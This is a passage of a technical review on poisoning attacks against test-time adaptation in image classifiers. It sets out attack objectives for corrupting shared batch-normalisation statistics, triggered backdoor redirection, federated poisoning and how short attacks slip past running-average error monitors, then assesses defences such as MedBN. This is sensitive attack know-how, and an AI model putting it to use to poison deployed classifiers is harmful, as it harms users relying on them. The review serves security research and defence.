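They replaced it with the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), which uses no labels. It relies on a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, a network's last-layer features for images of one class gather tightly around that class's mean, or centroid. The centroids also become equally distant from the overall mean, and the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest centroid. FCA is designed to undo this arrangement for the benign images in the batch.

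Write $h(x)$ for a benign image's last-layer features before the classifier adapts and $h'(x)$ for its features afterwards. Let $m_{\hat c}$ be the mean for all images in the batch with the same predicted label $\hat c$, let $m$ be the mean for the whole batch, and let $d$ be a distance based on the angle between two vectors. The attacker maximises

$$\sum_{x\in B}\Big[\,d\big(h'(x),m_{\hat c}\big)-d\big(h'(x),m\big)+p_{\hat c}(x)\,d\big(h(x),h'(x)\big)\Big]$$

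- The nearest centroid term pushes each benign image's features away from the centroid of its predicted class.
- The feature collapse term pulls them towards the overall mean, where the classes are hard to tell apart. It also steadies the search, because a small batch gives unreliable class centroids.
- The feature scattering term rewards any large change in the features between the two states of the classifier. Its weight is the probability of the predicted label, so the attack concentrates on images that the classifier was probably getting right.

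The first two terms in the published formulas use the features from before adaptation. The poison can't affect those, so Rifat and colleagues presumably mean the adapted features, which the formulas here use.

The experiments covered five methods that recompute the batch normalization (BN) statistics. Each batch had 200 images, 40 of them poisoned. The attacker could change each pixel of the poisoned images by up to 8/255 and used 100 search steps. The table gives the error on benign images under TeBN.

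| Benchmark | No attack | DIA with true labels | DIA with predicted labels | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.0% | 34.1% | 21.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.4% | 64.2% | 52.2% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 43.8% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 51.1% |

The results for Tent, EATA, SAR and SoTTA were similar, as one would expect if the attack works mainly through the shared statistics.

The scattering term accounts for most of the damage. Alone, it raised TeBN's error on CIFAR-10-C to 34.3%, about the same as DIA with true labels, compared with 21.2% for the centroid term alone and 23.2% for the collapse term alone. An attacker apparently doesn't need the true labels, because most of the model's original predictions were right and changing the features as much as possible is enough to disrupt them.

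FCA beats DIA on CIFAR-10-C, but a better attack that used labels, as DIA does, might beat both. DIA maximises a loss that has no upper limit, so it can keep raising the loss on a prediction that is already wrong, which adds no errors.

### Problems with the label argument

Rifat and colleagues attribute DIA's failure without true labels to errors in the predicted ones, but the results don't fit that explanation well. If those errors were the main reason, the attack should have held up best on CIFAR-10-C, where four out of five predictions were correct. Pushing the classifier away from its own predictions should still harm most of those images. Yet the attack achieved only one of the 14 points it achieved with true labels. On ImageNet-C, where more than 40% of the predictions were wrong, it kept about a third of its effect. Some other detail of the search may be responsible, such as when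 the attacker records the predictions. The claim that earlier attacks depend on true labels is therefore less well supported than the finding that FCA doesn't need them.

The theorem behind FCA also has a gap. It splits the error under attack into errors the classifier would have made anyway and errors from predictions that were correct but changeable. To compute the second part, the proof replaces the average of the product of "changeable" and "correct" with the product of their averages, which is valid only if the two are uncorrelated. In practice, predictions near a decision boundary are both easier to change and more often wrong. The theorem can still motivate the three terms, and the measured errors don't depend on it.

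In FCA's main experiments, the attacker has the latest weights and knows the adaptation method. The attacker also needs every benign image in the batch, because the loss is a sum over those images. Later papers have described FCA as more realistic than this. For example, *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* lists it as a grey-box attack without access to user data.

In a second set of experiments, the attacker knows only the model's initial weights but still sees the benign images. Only these experiments are truly grey-box. The error rate under FCA for TeBN on CIFAR-10-C fell from 38.9% to 36.0%, and Rifat and colleagues report that attacks typically lose about two points. The TeBN result is odd because TeBN never changes its learned weights, so the attacker knows them in both cases. At most, the statistics left over from the previous batch could differ. Part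 of the two-point loss may therefore have a cause other than hiding the weights.

The 69.91% error reported for SAR on CIFAR-100-C under FCA with the initial weights is probably a mistake. The error with the latest weights is 62.12%, which would mean that the attack did almost eight points more damage when the attacker knew less. Everywhere else in the comparison, FCA did slightly worse with less knowledge, and its errors for the other methods on that benchmark lie between 60.0% and 62.1%. A value near 60% would fit these results, and the printed figure is too doubtful to support any conclusion.

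Rifat and colleagues don't report error rates for the unadapted networks, so we can't tell from their tables whether poisoned adaptation was worse than none. Wu and colleagues measured a 60.2% error rate for an unadapted 50-layer network on ImageNet-C at the same severity, higher than the 51.1% under FCA. This suggests that adapting was still worthwhile but doesn't establish it, because Wu and colleagues' network was also less accurate than the one Rifat and colleagues used when both ran TeBN without an attack.

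### When the users share updates instead of images

An attacker may also reach other users without sending anything to the model they use. In federated learning, many devices (clients) keep their data local and share only their changes to a common model. A server averages these changes and sends the new model back to every client. *FedPoisonTTP* studies clients that adapt to their own unlabelled images and then share the result. Benign clients' batches contain no poison, so the attack can reach them only through the average.

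The attack builds on NHE, BLE and the feature constraint, which it simplifies to matching means and variances. The new element is a forecast of the next average. The attacker takes the recent changes in the shared model, subtracts an estimate of their own contribution, and obtains $\Delta_{\text{others}}$, the expected change from everyone else. For a possible poisoned update $\Delta_a$, the predicted model is

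$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\,\big(\Delta_{\text{others}}+\Delta_a\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the server's step size. When the real model arrives, the attacker corrects the forecast by distillation. *FedPoisonTTP* calls this grey-box, but the attacker receives the shared weights in every round, which is far more than Su and colleagues allow. Seeing everything would have added little. With NHE and the constraint, it lowered the benign clients' accuracy by only about another half a point.

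The threat model describes a single malicious client, but the main experiments have five malicious clients out of ten. Half of each malicious client's images are poisoned, or a quarter of all images. The table gives accuracy, not error, when the server combines the clients' updates by a plain weighted average. Three other ways of combining them gave nearly the same results.

| Benchmark and method | No attack, sharing | Benign clients under attack, sharing | Benign clients under attack, no sharing | Benign clients, frozen model |
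|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 81.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | 68.1% | 55.2% | 67.2% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 65.9% | 50.7% | 61.7% | 53.2% |

CoTTA appears to lose more accuracy than Tent, the opposite of what Su and colleagues found. *FedPoisonTTP* attributes this to CoTTA updating more weights, but the results without sharing suggest another explanation. Poison can't reach the benign clients when no clients share, yet CoTTA's accuracy for them was still 3.3 points lower on CIFAR-10-C and 4.5 points lower on CIFAR-100-C than when all ten clients were benign and none shared. Something other than the attack must have caused that difference. If the baseline is the same benign clients without sharing, Tent and CoTTA both lost three to four points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 to 12 on CIFAR-100-C.

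Most of these clients still did better than they would have with a frozen model, but they gained little or nothing from sharing. When all ten clients were benign, their accuracy with and without sharing differed by less than half a point for both methods on both benchmarks. In this experiment, clients could have adapted alone and kept the benefit of adaptation without being exposed to the attack.

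### Was the risk overstated?

The two ICLR papers disagree mainly because they study different attackers and victims. The table compares their assumptions with those of the first attacks.

| | DIA (Wu and colleagues) | TePA (Cong and colleagues) | Su and colleagues | FCA (Rifat and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the attacker knows | Current | None | Initial | Current |
| Sees other users' images | Yes | No | No | Yes |
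| Knows their true labels | For indiscriminate attacks | No | No | No |
| Poison shares their batch | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Largest pixel change | Unlimited in the main tests | 32/255 | 77/255 | 8/255 |

Both papers tested SAR on CIFAR-10-C. Su and colleagues raised its error by eight points with half of the traffic and very large pixel changes. Rifat and colleagues raised it by 18 points with a fifth of the batch and changes almost ten times smaller. The networks and corruption severities differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but sharing a batch with the victims and seeing their images seems to help the attacker much more than a larger budget. Tent's error rose more under Su and colleagues' attack, by 54 points compared with 18 under Rifat and colleagues', because Tent has little to stop poison from accumulating in its weights over a long stream.

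The results also depend on which adaptation methods are tested. CoTTA and ROID, the two least damaged in the tests by Su and colleagues, were not among the five that Rifat and colleagues attacked. The charge of exaggeration is fair for methods that average their weights, as long as the poison stays out of the victims' batches. It doesn't hold for Tent and RPL, because the more restricted attacker did more damage to them than Cong and colleagues had reported.

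Neither paper tests the attacker who seems most plausible for a service that batches incoming images automatically, someone who can't see other people's images but whose own images land in the same batches. Su and colleagues reasonably prevent the attacker from seeing benign images, but they also keep malicious and benign images in separate batches. That second restriction depends on how the service forms its batches, not on what the attacker knows.

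*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* studies this kind of attacker, who has the initial weights, doesn't know the adaptation method and can change each pixel by at most 16/255. It tests whether images carrying a chosen trigger pattern receive a chosen wrong label. Both ICLR attacks did poorly in their original form. On CIFAR-10-C, 5% to 9% of triggered images received the chosen label, compared with about 3% without an attack, and on ImageNet-C none did. Neither attack was designed for triggers, so these results aren't evidence that they fail to increase ordinary errors.

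The same paper then tests versions of both attacks that were re-optimised on simulated batches made entirely from the attacker's own pictures. FCA's success rate rose to between 50% and 63% on CIFAR-10-C and between 72% and 96% on ImageNet-C, although the attacker still saw none of the victims' images. An attack through shared batch statistics can therefore work even when the attacker has to guess the rest of the batch.

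## Can an attacker redirect only chosen images?

Attacks on a whole class cause a suspicious rise in one label. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, published by Nguyen and colleagues in May 2026, presents an attack designed to avoid this. The attacker chooses a target label and a trigger, which is either a small patch or a wave pattern laid over the whole picture. The attacker wants any image with the trigger to receive the target label, whatever it shows, and the other images to receive their usual mix of labels.

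The trigger and the poison arrive separately. The attacker might stick a patch on an object that someone else later photographs, or hide a marker in content that another person's application processes. The attacker also submits poisoned images, which must be in the same batch as the triggered one. These carry small pixel changes, computed beforehand and limited to 16/255 of the range, and don't need the trigger.

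### Rehearsing with the attacker's own pictures

The attacker has the classifier's initial weights but can't see anyone else's images, so the attacker's own pictures stand in for them. In each round of the search, the attacker randomly divides these pictures into three groups. The first represents the victims' images and receives the trigger. The second serves as the poison and carries the current pixel changes. The third represents innocent users' images and is left unchanged. The group sizes also vary at random, and over many rounds every picture is used as poison. Because the pixel changes have to work in many different batches, they are more likely to work in a real batch the attacker has never seen.

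Write $V$ and $S$ for the victim and poison groups in their original state, $\hat V$ and $\hat S$ for the same groups with the trigger and the pixel changes added, and $B$ for the untouched group. Let $p(x;\,\cdot)$ be the prediction for image $x$ when the classifier processes it in the given batch. The attack loss rewards the target label $\tilde y$ on triggered pictures:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\frac{1}{|\hat V|}\sum_{x\in \hat V}\log p_{\tilde y}\big(x;\,\hat V\cup\hat S\cup B\big)$$

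The stealth loss penalises any change in the predictions for untouched pictures:

$$L_{\text{stealth}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(x;\,V\cup S\cup B)\,\Big\|\,p(x;\,\hat V\cup\hat S\cup B)\Big)$$

The stealthy version of DIA needed the real benign images and their true labels. This loss needs neither, because it compares the model's predictions on the attacker's images with and without the attack.

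Nguyen and colleagues describe the search as simulating adaptation, but it keeps the initial weights fixed and simulates only the shared batch normalization (BN) statistics, as the shortcut in DIA does. Their appendix confirms that the attack works through these statistics.

### Putting success before stealth

The two losses conflicted in 99.9% of the steps, with their gradients with respect to the pixel changes pointing in broadly opposite directions. This happens because the poison can redirect triggered pictures only by changing statistics that the untouched pictures share, while the stealth loss is lowest when the untouched pictures' predictions stay the same.

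If the attacker simply adds the two gradients, the stealth gradient can cancel most of the progress on the attack, or even reverse it. The method of Nguyen and colleagues starts from the attack gradient $a$ and allows only a limited correction towards the stealth gradient $c$. It chooses the step direction $d$ by solving

$$\max_{d}\;\min_{0\le w\le 1}\;\big(wa+(1-w)c\big)^{\top}d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-a\|_M\le\gamma\,\|a\|,\quad 0<\gamma<1$$

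The step is chosen to be as useful as possible under the least favourable weighting $w$ of the two goals, which the inner minimum selects. The constraint keeps the correction shorter than $a$, so the step always retains some progress on the attack. The subscript $M$ marks a distorted measure of length, which counts a move from $a$ towards $c$ as longer the more the two gradients disagree. If the strength of this penalty is 1, for example, exactly opposite gradients cut the permitted correction in that direction to 58% of its normal length.

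The paper proves that a small enough step lowers the attack loss, but only in the attacker's own rehearsal and before the attacker clips the pixel changes to their limit. In practice, about 3% of the clipped steps failed to lower the loss, and rejecting them hardly changed the results.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of combining the losses on CIFAR-10-C, using the wave trigger. The table averages their results over Tent, RPL, EATA and DeYO, a more recent method that also filters the images it learns from.

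| Search method | Triggered images given the target label | Accuracy on benign images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 74% |
| Attack loss alone | 99% | 31% |
| Attack and stealth losses added | 49% | 64% |
| Limited correction, ordinary length | 85% | 47% |
| Limited correction, distorted length (full method) | 91% | 42% |

Two standard techniques for training one model on conflicting tasks, PCGrad and CAGrad, reached only 36% and 50%, because they give both goals equal weight. Most of the improvement over simple addition comes from limiting the correction. The distorted measure of length then adds six points of success but lowers benign accuracy by about six points, so it mainly trades one for the other.

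### How often it works, and what else it breaks

In the main experiments, the attacker supplied half of each batch. The trigger appeared in 9% of the other users' images, or about 5% of the whole batch. The five adaptation methods were the four above and SAR, all on networks with BN layers. Nguyen and colleagues used a 32-layer residual network at all five corruption severities for the CIFAR benchmarks, and a 50-layer one at the middle severity for ImageNet-C. An attack succeeds when a triggered image receives the target label. The success ranges in the table cover the five methods, and the accuracies are averages.

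| Benchmark | Success, wave trigger | Success, patch trigger | Benign accuracy, no attack | Benign accuracy, attack | Accuracy, no adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 90–96% | 79–93% | 73.8% | 43.7% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67–81% | 88–93% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 95–97% | 88–92% | 49.6% | 27.1% | 37.5% |

Without an attack, fewer than 4% of triggered images received the target label on any benchmark, so the trigger alone has little effect. The class-wise attacks of Su and colleagues and Rifat and colleagues, re-optimised for this task, were less successful on every benchmark.

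The attack is much less selective than intended. With Tent and the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C, benign accuracy fell from 74.3% to 42.9%. Out of 100 images from other users, nine had the trigger, and the attacker redirected about eight of them but also caused at least 28 additional mistakes among the other 91. On ImageNet-C, benign users would have done better with a classifier that didn't adapt. They still gained from adaptation on the CIFAR benchmarks, but that comparison favours the poisoned classifier because the frozen network was unusually weak. On CIFAR-10-C, the frozen network labelled 20.5% of images correctly across all severities, while the one used by Su and colleagues labelled 56% correctly even at the highest severity.

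Smaller pixel changes make the attack harder to notice but less successful. Under the same conditions, reducing the limit on pixel changes from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the success rate against Tent from 90% to 73% and raised benign accuracy to 59%. At 4/255, the success rate was 56% and benign accuracy was 65%.

On CIFAR-10-C, replacing the 32-layer network with a 50-layer one reduced the attack's success rate to between 37% and 76%, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers better to the smaller network. However, it succeeded at least 88% of the time against the 50-layer network on ImageNet-C, so depth alone can't explain the difference. The wave trigger's success rate against Tent also varied with the kind of shift, from 76% on images with altered brightness to 97% on those with altered contrast.

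### The attacker has to be in the batch, in numbers

As designed, the attack affects triggered images only when they share a batch with the attacker's poison. Nguyen and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that an attacker might have to flood the service to share a batch with a victim. They report no test in which triggered images arrive after the poison has stopped. Since the search does not account for a weight update, there is little reason to expect the trigger to keep working then, although other damage to the weights could remain.

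The attacker also has to supply a large share of the batch, as the results for Tent with the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C show:

| Attacker's share of the batch | Success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 43% |
| 40% | 61% | 65% |
| 30% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 15% | 76% |

The other four methods followed the same pattern, succeeding 15% to 17% of the time when 20% of the batch was poisoned. By the formula for a single BN channel, even extreme poison can't push a benign activation below −1.0 when half of the batch is poisoned, or below −0.5 when a fifth is. But DIA succeeded in 83% to 93% of its trials on CIFAR-10-C with a fifth of the batch poisoned. Most of that success seems to depend on unlimited pixel changes and on access that an ordinary user lacks.

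The number of triggered images mattered less. Reducing them from 9% to 6% of other users' images lowered the success rate against Tent by about two points. A single triggered image in a large batch is harder to redirect, because several triggered images help shift the shared statistics in a consistent direction.

### A backdoor planted in training lasts longer and does less collateral damage

Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, describe the standard way to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds the trigger to a few training images, gives them all the target label and slips them into the training set. The model learns to associate the trigger with the label, and that association stays in its weights. The usual measure of success for a trigger $T$ is

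$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x))=\tilde y\;\big|\;y\ne\tilde y\big]$$

which leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. From then on, the attacker can redirect any image by adding the trigger, without sending anything else.

In the test-time attack, the poison instead changes the normalisation, for that batch only, so that features already present in a triggered image favour the target label. The classifier cannot learn what the trigger should mean, because it is given no labelled examples of it.

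A planted backdoor also needs much less poison, if the attacker can reach the training data. *BaDExpert* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoored inputs, poisons 0.3% of the training set for a patch trigger and 2% for the wave trigger. These shares aren't directly comparable with half of a test batch, since the model sees the training images many times and the effect is permanent.

A planted backdoor can leave ordinary predictions almost unchanged. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a backdoored network labelled 81.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.4% for an unpoisoned one. When the images contained the trigger, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 10.1%. The attacker in that experiment controlled the training and could pick the best of 50 attempts. A test-time attacker has no such control, but has the advantage of being able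 to attack a clean model from a trustworthy source.

Planted backdoors leave evidence that an operator can inspect. Tsipras and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000 and ranked the training set by how badly a separately trained classifier predicted each label. The 300 worst-predicted images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them obviously mislabelled. An operator can't run this check on images submitted at test time, because they have no labels.

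### What an operator without labels could notice

Nguyen and colleagues measure stealth by comparing how often the classifier predicts each label with and without the attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the KL divergence between the two distributions was about 0.006 for their attack and more than 0.03 for class-wise attacks. If ten labels were equally common and one of them accounted for the whole change, a divergence of 0.006 would mean that label rose from 10% to about 13% of predictions, and 0.03 would mean it rose to about 18%.

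This measure can miss much of the damage. If cats and dogs were equally common and a classifier swapped their labels, the label frequencies would not change. The attack can likewise cause dozens of mistakes in a batch without making any label stand out. The stealth goal also excludes the triggered images, which an operator would see. If eight of every 100 users' images switched to the target label, as in the main tests, that label's share would rise from 10% to about 18%. The attacker's own images would partly hide this rise in a count of the whole batch, and an attacker with only one victim would barely affect the count.

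The fall in accuracy should be easier to detect, provided the operator can estimate accuracy without labels. *AETTA* (2024) does this by running the model repeatedly with some units randomly switched off and measuring how much the predictions disagree. It also lowers its accuracy estimate when the predictions concentrate on a few labels. The sample-wise attack is designed to avoid that concentration, so detection would depend mainly on whether the damaged predictions disagree across runs.

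Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, propose a monitor based on the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus its highest predicted probability. The monitor counts the images whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and uses the count to calculate a lower bound on the average error since deployment. After each model update, it resets the threshold using 1,000 labelled images from the original training conditions. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance, usually five percentage points. In tests without an attacker, it detected heavy noise on ImageNet-C within 25 steps and also detected a model that had collapsed to a single label.

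Short attacks could escape this alarm because it tracks a running average. If an attack raises the benign error by 31 points in one batch out of 100, the average rises by only 0.3 points. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm would sound only if the attacker poisoned about one batch in six. An operator could average over a shorter period, but then ordinary difficult batches would cause more false alarms. Poison could also distort the uncertainty count. Nguyen and colleagues found that the classifier was more certain about their poisoned images, which make up half the batch, than about benign ones.

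The operator can at least check in advance whether one user's image can affect another's result. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) treated the separation of users' data within a batch as a security property and built a tool that tries to prove it from a model's computation graph. They were looking for models altered to copy data between users, but also found more than 200 public models with unintended leaks, caused by a method of compressing numbers that depends on the whole batch. A classifier that recomputes BN statistics from a mixed batch lacks this separation by design.

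## Which defences hold when the attacker allows for them?

An operator who keeps recomputing BN statistics from mixed batches has to limit how far one person's image can shift those statistics. If the method also updates weights, the operator has to limit those updates too. Researchers have proposed defences for both, but many of the tests use poison made for an undefended classifier. Such poison can fail for reasons that an attacker who knows about the defence could easily work around. Researchers have tested few of these defences against a good adaptive attack, which is an attack designed around a particular defence.

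### Blending in the training statistics

The attacker can't change the statistics saved from training, so Wu and colleagues blended them with the batch's own. If $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ come from training and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ from the test batch, each layer uses

$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_s+(1-\tau)\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\tau\sigma_s^2+(1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

The paper describes $\tau=0$ as the setting that ignores the test batch, which contradicts this formula. But its results agree with the formula. As $\tau$ rose, both the attack's success rate and the accuracy on corrupted images generally fell, as expected when the classifier relies less on the batch.

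In the earlier worked example, ten poisoned activations of 10 in a batch of 200 shrank a benign activation of 1.0 to about 0.21. If the training statistics are a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, setting $\tau=0.6$ gives a blended mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.70, and the benign activation becomes 0.47. More extreme poison still does damage. For a poisoned share $r$, every benign activation in the channel approaches

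$$-\sqrt{(1-\tau)\,\frac{r}{1-r}}$$

as the poison grows. With 5% poison that is −0.15, compared with −0.23 without blending, and the differences between benign images still vanish. Blending also gives up part of the adaptation. If fog raises every activation in a channel by 1, a classifier with $\tau=0.6$ corrects only 0.4 of the change.

On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. Wu and colleagues' attack disturbs the last BN layers most, so they then used only the training statistics in the last eight, keeping $\tau$ at 0.6 elsewhere. On an ordinary network, this lowered the success rate of 20 poisoned images in 200 by about another 40 percentage points. Using only the training statistics in up to 16 layers lowered accuracy by about two points. At best, the two measures together cut the success rate by about 50 points, so an attack that had always worked still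 worked about half the time.

Park and colleagues tested the same combination on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with 40 of 200 images poisoned. The success rate of the targeted attack, which aims for one chosen wrong label, fell from 83.9% to 33.9%. The combination helped far less against the indiscriminate attack, which aims to lower accuracy in general and still produced an error of 28.0%, compared with 31.0% under TeBN.

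### A sturdier base network

Adversarial training means training a network on images altered to fool it. Wu and colleagues reasoned that this also exposes the network to unusual BN statistics, which should make it less sensitive to poisoned statistics. They downloaded two adversarially trained 50-layer ImageNet networks and attacked each while it used TeBN. They chose TeBN because their attack doesn't account for the weight updates Tent makes, so a test on Tent could make a defence look stronger than it is.

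On adversarially trained networks, the success rate with eight poisoned images in a batch of 200 was about 80 percentage points lower than on an ordinary network. With 32, it was back above 70%. Adversarial training therefore raises the number of images the attacker needs, but 32 is still only 16% of the batch. Adding the blend with $\tau=0.6$ cut the success rate with 20 poisoned images to about 20%. Recomputing the BN statistics still improved these networks' accuracy on corrupted images.

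Park and colleagues object that an operator often can't retrain the model and that adversarial training lowers accuracy. The first objection doesn't apply when the operator can download a suitable network that someone has already published, as Wu and colleagues did.

### Replacing the mean with the median

Park and colleagues' own defence, median batch normalisation (MedBN), replaces the mean in each BN layer with the median:

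$$\eta_c=\operatorname{med}_{b,h,w}\,z_{bchw},\qquad \rho_c^2=\frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w}(z_{bchw}-\eta_c)^2$$

It needs no extra training and works with any adaptation method that recomputes BN statistics.

If fewer than half of the values are poisoned, the median stays between the smallest and largest benign values, however extreme the poison is. Suppose that $m$ of $n$ values are poisoned, with $m<n/2$. If the median were above every benign value, then at least $n-m$ values, which is more than half of them, would lie below it. But at most half of the values can lie below a median. The same argument rules out a median below every benign value.

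How far the median moves within that range depends on the poisoned share $r$. If all the poison lies above the benign values, the median sits at the benign values' quantile $1/(2(1-r))$. For benign activations with a standard normal distribution, the median shifts by about 0.07 with 5% poison, 0.32 with 20% and 0.97 with 40%. The shift is no longer bounded once the poisoned share reaches 50%.

MedBN protects the centre but not the scale, because it still averages the squared deviations. Take 190 standard normal activations and 10 poisoned ones at 10. The centre moves to about 0.07, and

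$$\rho^2\approx\frac{190\,(1+0.07^2)+10\,(10-0.07)^2}{200}\approx 5.9$$

The standard deviation is about 2.43, slightly more than the 2.39 under ordinary BN, because MedBN measures deviations from a centre farther from the poison. A benign 0 stays close to 0, whereas ordinary BN lowers it to −0.21. But two benign activations that were 1.0 apart end up 0.41 apart, almost the same as under ordinary BN. More extreme poison can squeeze all the benign activations towards zero, so the attacker can still flatten a channel but can no longer push it far in a chosen direction.

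Park and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C with TeBN are consistent with this. Without an attack, the error rate was 14.9% with ordinary BN and 15.2% with MedBN.

| Poisoned images in 200 | Targeted success, ordinary BN | Targeted success, MedBN | Benign error under indiscriminate attack, ordinary BN | Benign error under indiscriminate attack, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6% | 7.1% | 19.1% | 16.4% |
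| 20 | 42.0% | 10.3% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| 40 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 31.0% | 22.3% |
| 60 | 96.7% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 28.0% |
| 80 | 99.5% | 38.3% | 50.5% | 34.2% |

With 40 poisoned images, MedBN prevented more than three quarters of the targeted attack's successes but only a little over half of the extra errors caused by the indiscriminate attack. But the unprotected scale isn't always easy to exploit. On ImageNet-C, 20 poisoned images in 200 raised MedBN's error by only 0.2 points, and MedBN cut the targeted attack's success rate from 97.8% to 0.4%.

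Without an attack, MedBN raised the error by less than one point on the small-image benchmarks and by 2.9 points on ImageNet-C. It also protects less well in small batches. In batches of 16 images, about a fifth of them poisoned, the targeted attack succeeded 29.1% of the time on CIFAR-10-C.

MedBN also worked in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene instead of classifying the whole image. Park and colleagues tested it on batches of three scenes, one of them poisoned. The attack gave a chosen pixel the wrong label in 69% of trials with ordinary BN and in none with MedBN.

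The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from $\eta_c$, can protect the scale too. In the worked example, the poison would raise it only from 0.67 to 0.72. With 40 poisoned images on CIFAR-10-C, MAD cut the targeted attack's success rate to 2.9%. But it raised the error without an attack to 18.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 85.1% on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C error is worse than the 82.1% that Su and colleagues measured for a frozen 50-layer network at the same severity.

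Rescaling MAD might avoid part of that accuracy loss, but Park and colleagues report no test of it. For normally distributed values, MAD is only about 0.67 of the standard deviation, so statisticians usually multiply it by 1.48 to make the two comparable. Park and colleagues' formula omits this factor, which would make all activations about 48% larger than those the next layer received in training.

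### How hard did anyone try to break MedBN?

In Park and colleagues' main tests, the attacker knows about MedBN and optimises the poisoned images against it. They also tried what they call an adaptive attack, which adds a penalty on the gap between the poisoned images' median and the benign images' median. Against Tent with MedBN, this attack succeeded in 7.5% of trials, compared with 18.4% without the penalty. The penalty also reduced the attack's success against ordinary BN, from 72.4% to 31.9%. Keeping the two medians close restricts the attacker without exploiting any weakness in MedBN. An attack on the scale, which MedBN doesn't protect, would be a more serious test.

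*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* raises a separate concern that MedBN could look stronger than it is because of gradient masking, which can make a gradient search fail even when effective poison exists. A small change to any activation other than the median leaves the median unchanged, so the median gives the search no signal about how to alter those activations. The masking is only partial, because the squared deviations still provide a gradient.

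Nguyen and colleagues crafted their poison on the original network, which used ordinary batch normalisation, and sent it to a classifier defended by MedBN. On CIFAR-10-C, the defended classifier gave 72% to 84% of triggered images the attacker's label, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method, compared with 79% to 96% without MedBN.

This doesn't refute the guarantee for batches in which a minority of images are poisoned, because Nguyen and colleagues' attacker supplied half of each batch. When exactly half of the values are poisoned, Park and colleagues' rule for choosing the median can pick a poisoned one. Nguyen and colleagues report MedBN results only for this default share, and their attack weakens even against ordinary BN as that share falls. For an attacker who supplies less than half the batch, the highest success rate against MedBN on CIFAR-10-C is therefore still Park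 and colleagues' 38.3%, with 80 poisoned images in 200. Whether poison made on ordinary BN would do better at that share is unknown.

### Filters, flat minima and a revealing comparison

EATA, ETA and SAR all skip images with high-entropy predictions. SAR also makes sharpness-aware updates, which choose the adapted weights $\phi$ by solving

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|e\|\le R}\;\ell(\phi+e)$$

where $\ell$ is the entropy and $e$ is any small change to the weights, up to size $R$. At such a flat minimum, one noisy image with a large gradient should do little harm.

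Neither safeguard addresses the shared statistics. SoTTA combines a filter and sharpness-aware updates with a moving average of the BN statistics, in which each new batch counts for only part of the total. Park and colleagues also tested such an average by itself, starting from the training statistics and giving each new batch a weight of 0.2. Their results, with 40 poisoned images in 200 on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C, let us compare the parts:

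| Method | Safeguards | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeBN | None | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| ETA | Filter | 75.1% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| SAR | Filter, sharpness-aware updates | 77.4% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| SoTTA | Filter, sharpness-aware updates, averaged statistics | 21.5% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Moving average alone | Averaged statistics | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |

These are success rates for targeted attacks. Averaging the statistics seems to provide nearly all of SoTTA's protection. SAR's lower figure on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that sharpness-aware updates help. The attack's success rate against SAR was exactly two thirds on eight of the 15 corruptions, which looks more like one failed run in three than steady protection.

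A moving average does well here partly because the attacker poisons a single batch after a run of benign ones. An attacker who poisons every batch in the same direction can gradually shift the average. At a weight of 0.2 per batch, 89% of the statistics come from poisoned batches after ten steps. When Park and colleagues used their indiscriminate attack on every batch instead of just one, the error under the moving average rose from 21.7% to 28.8%, while TeBN's error rose by only 4.3 points. Rifat and colleagues found SoTTA about as vulnerable to their Feature Collapse Attack as the other methods they tested.

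### Five protections for the weights

Su and colleagues tested safeguards for the weight route by adding them to plain entropy minimisation (the method Tent uses). They poisoned half of the stream, with the poison in separate batches. The table shows the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images under their confidently wrong poison (BLE) and their high-entropy poison (NHE). Without an attack, the error was 43.8% with no adaptation and 19.7% with Tent.

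| Protection | BLE | NHE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Filter and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
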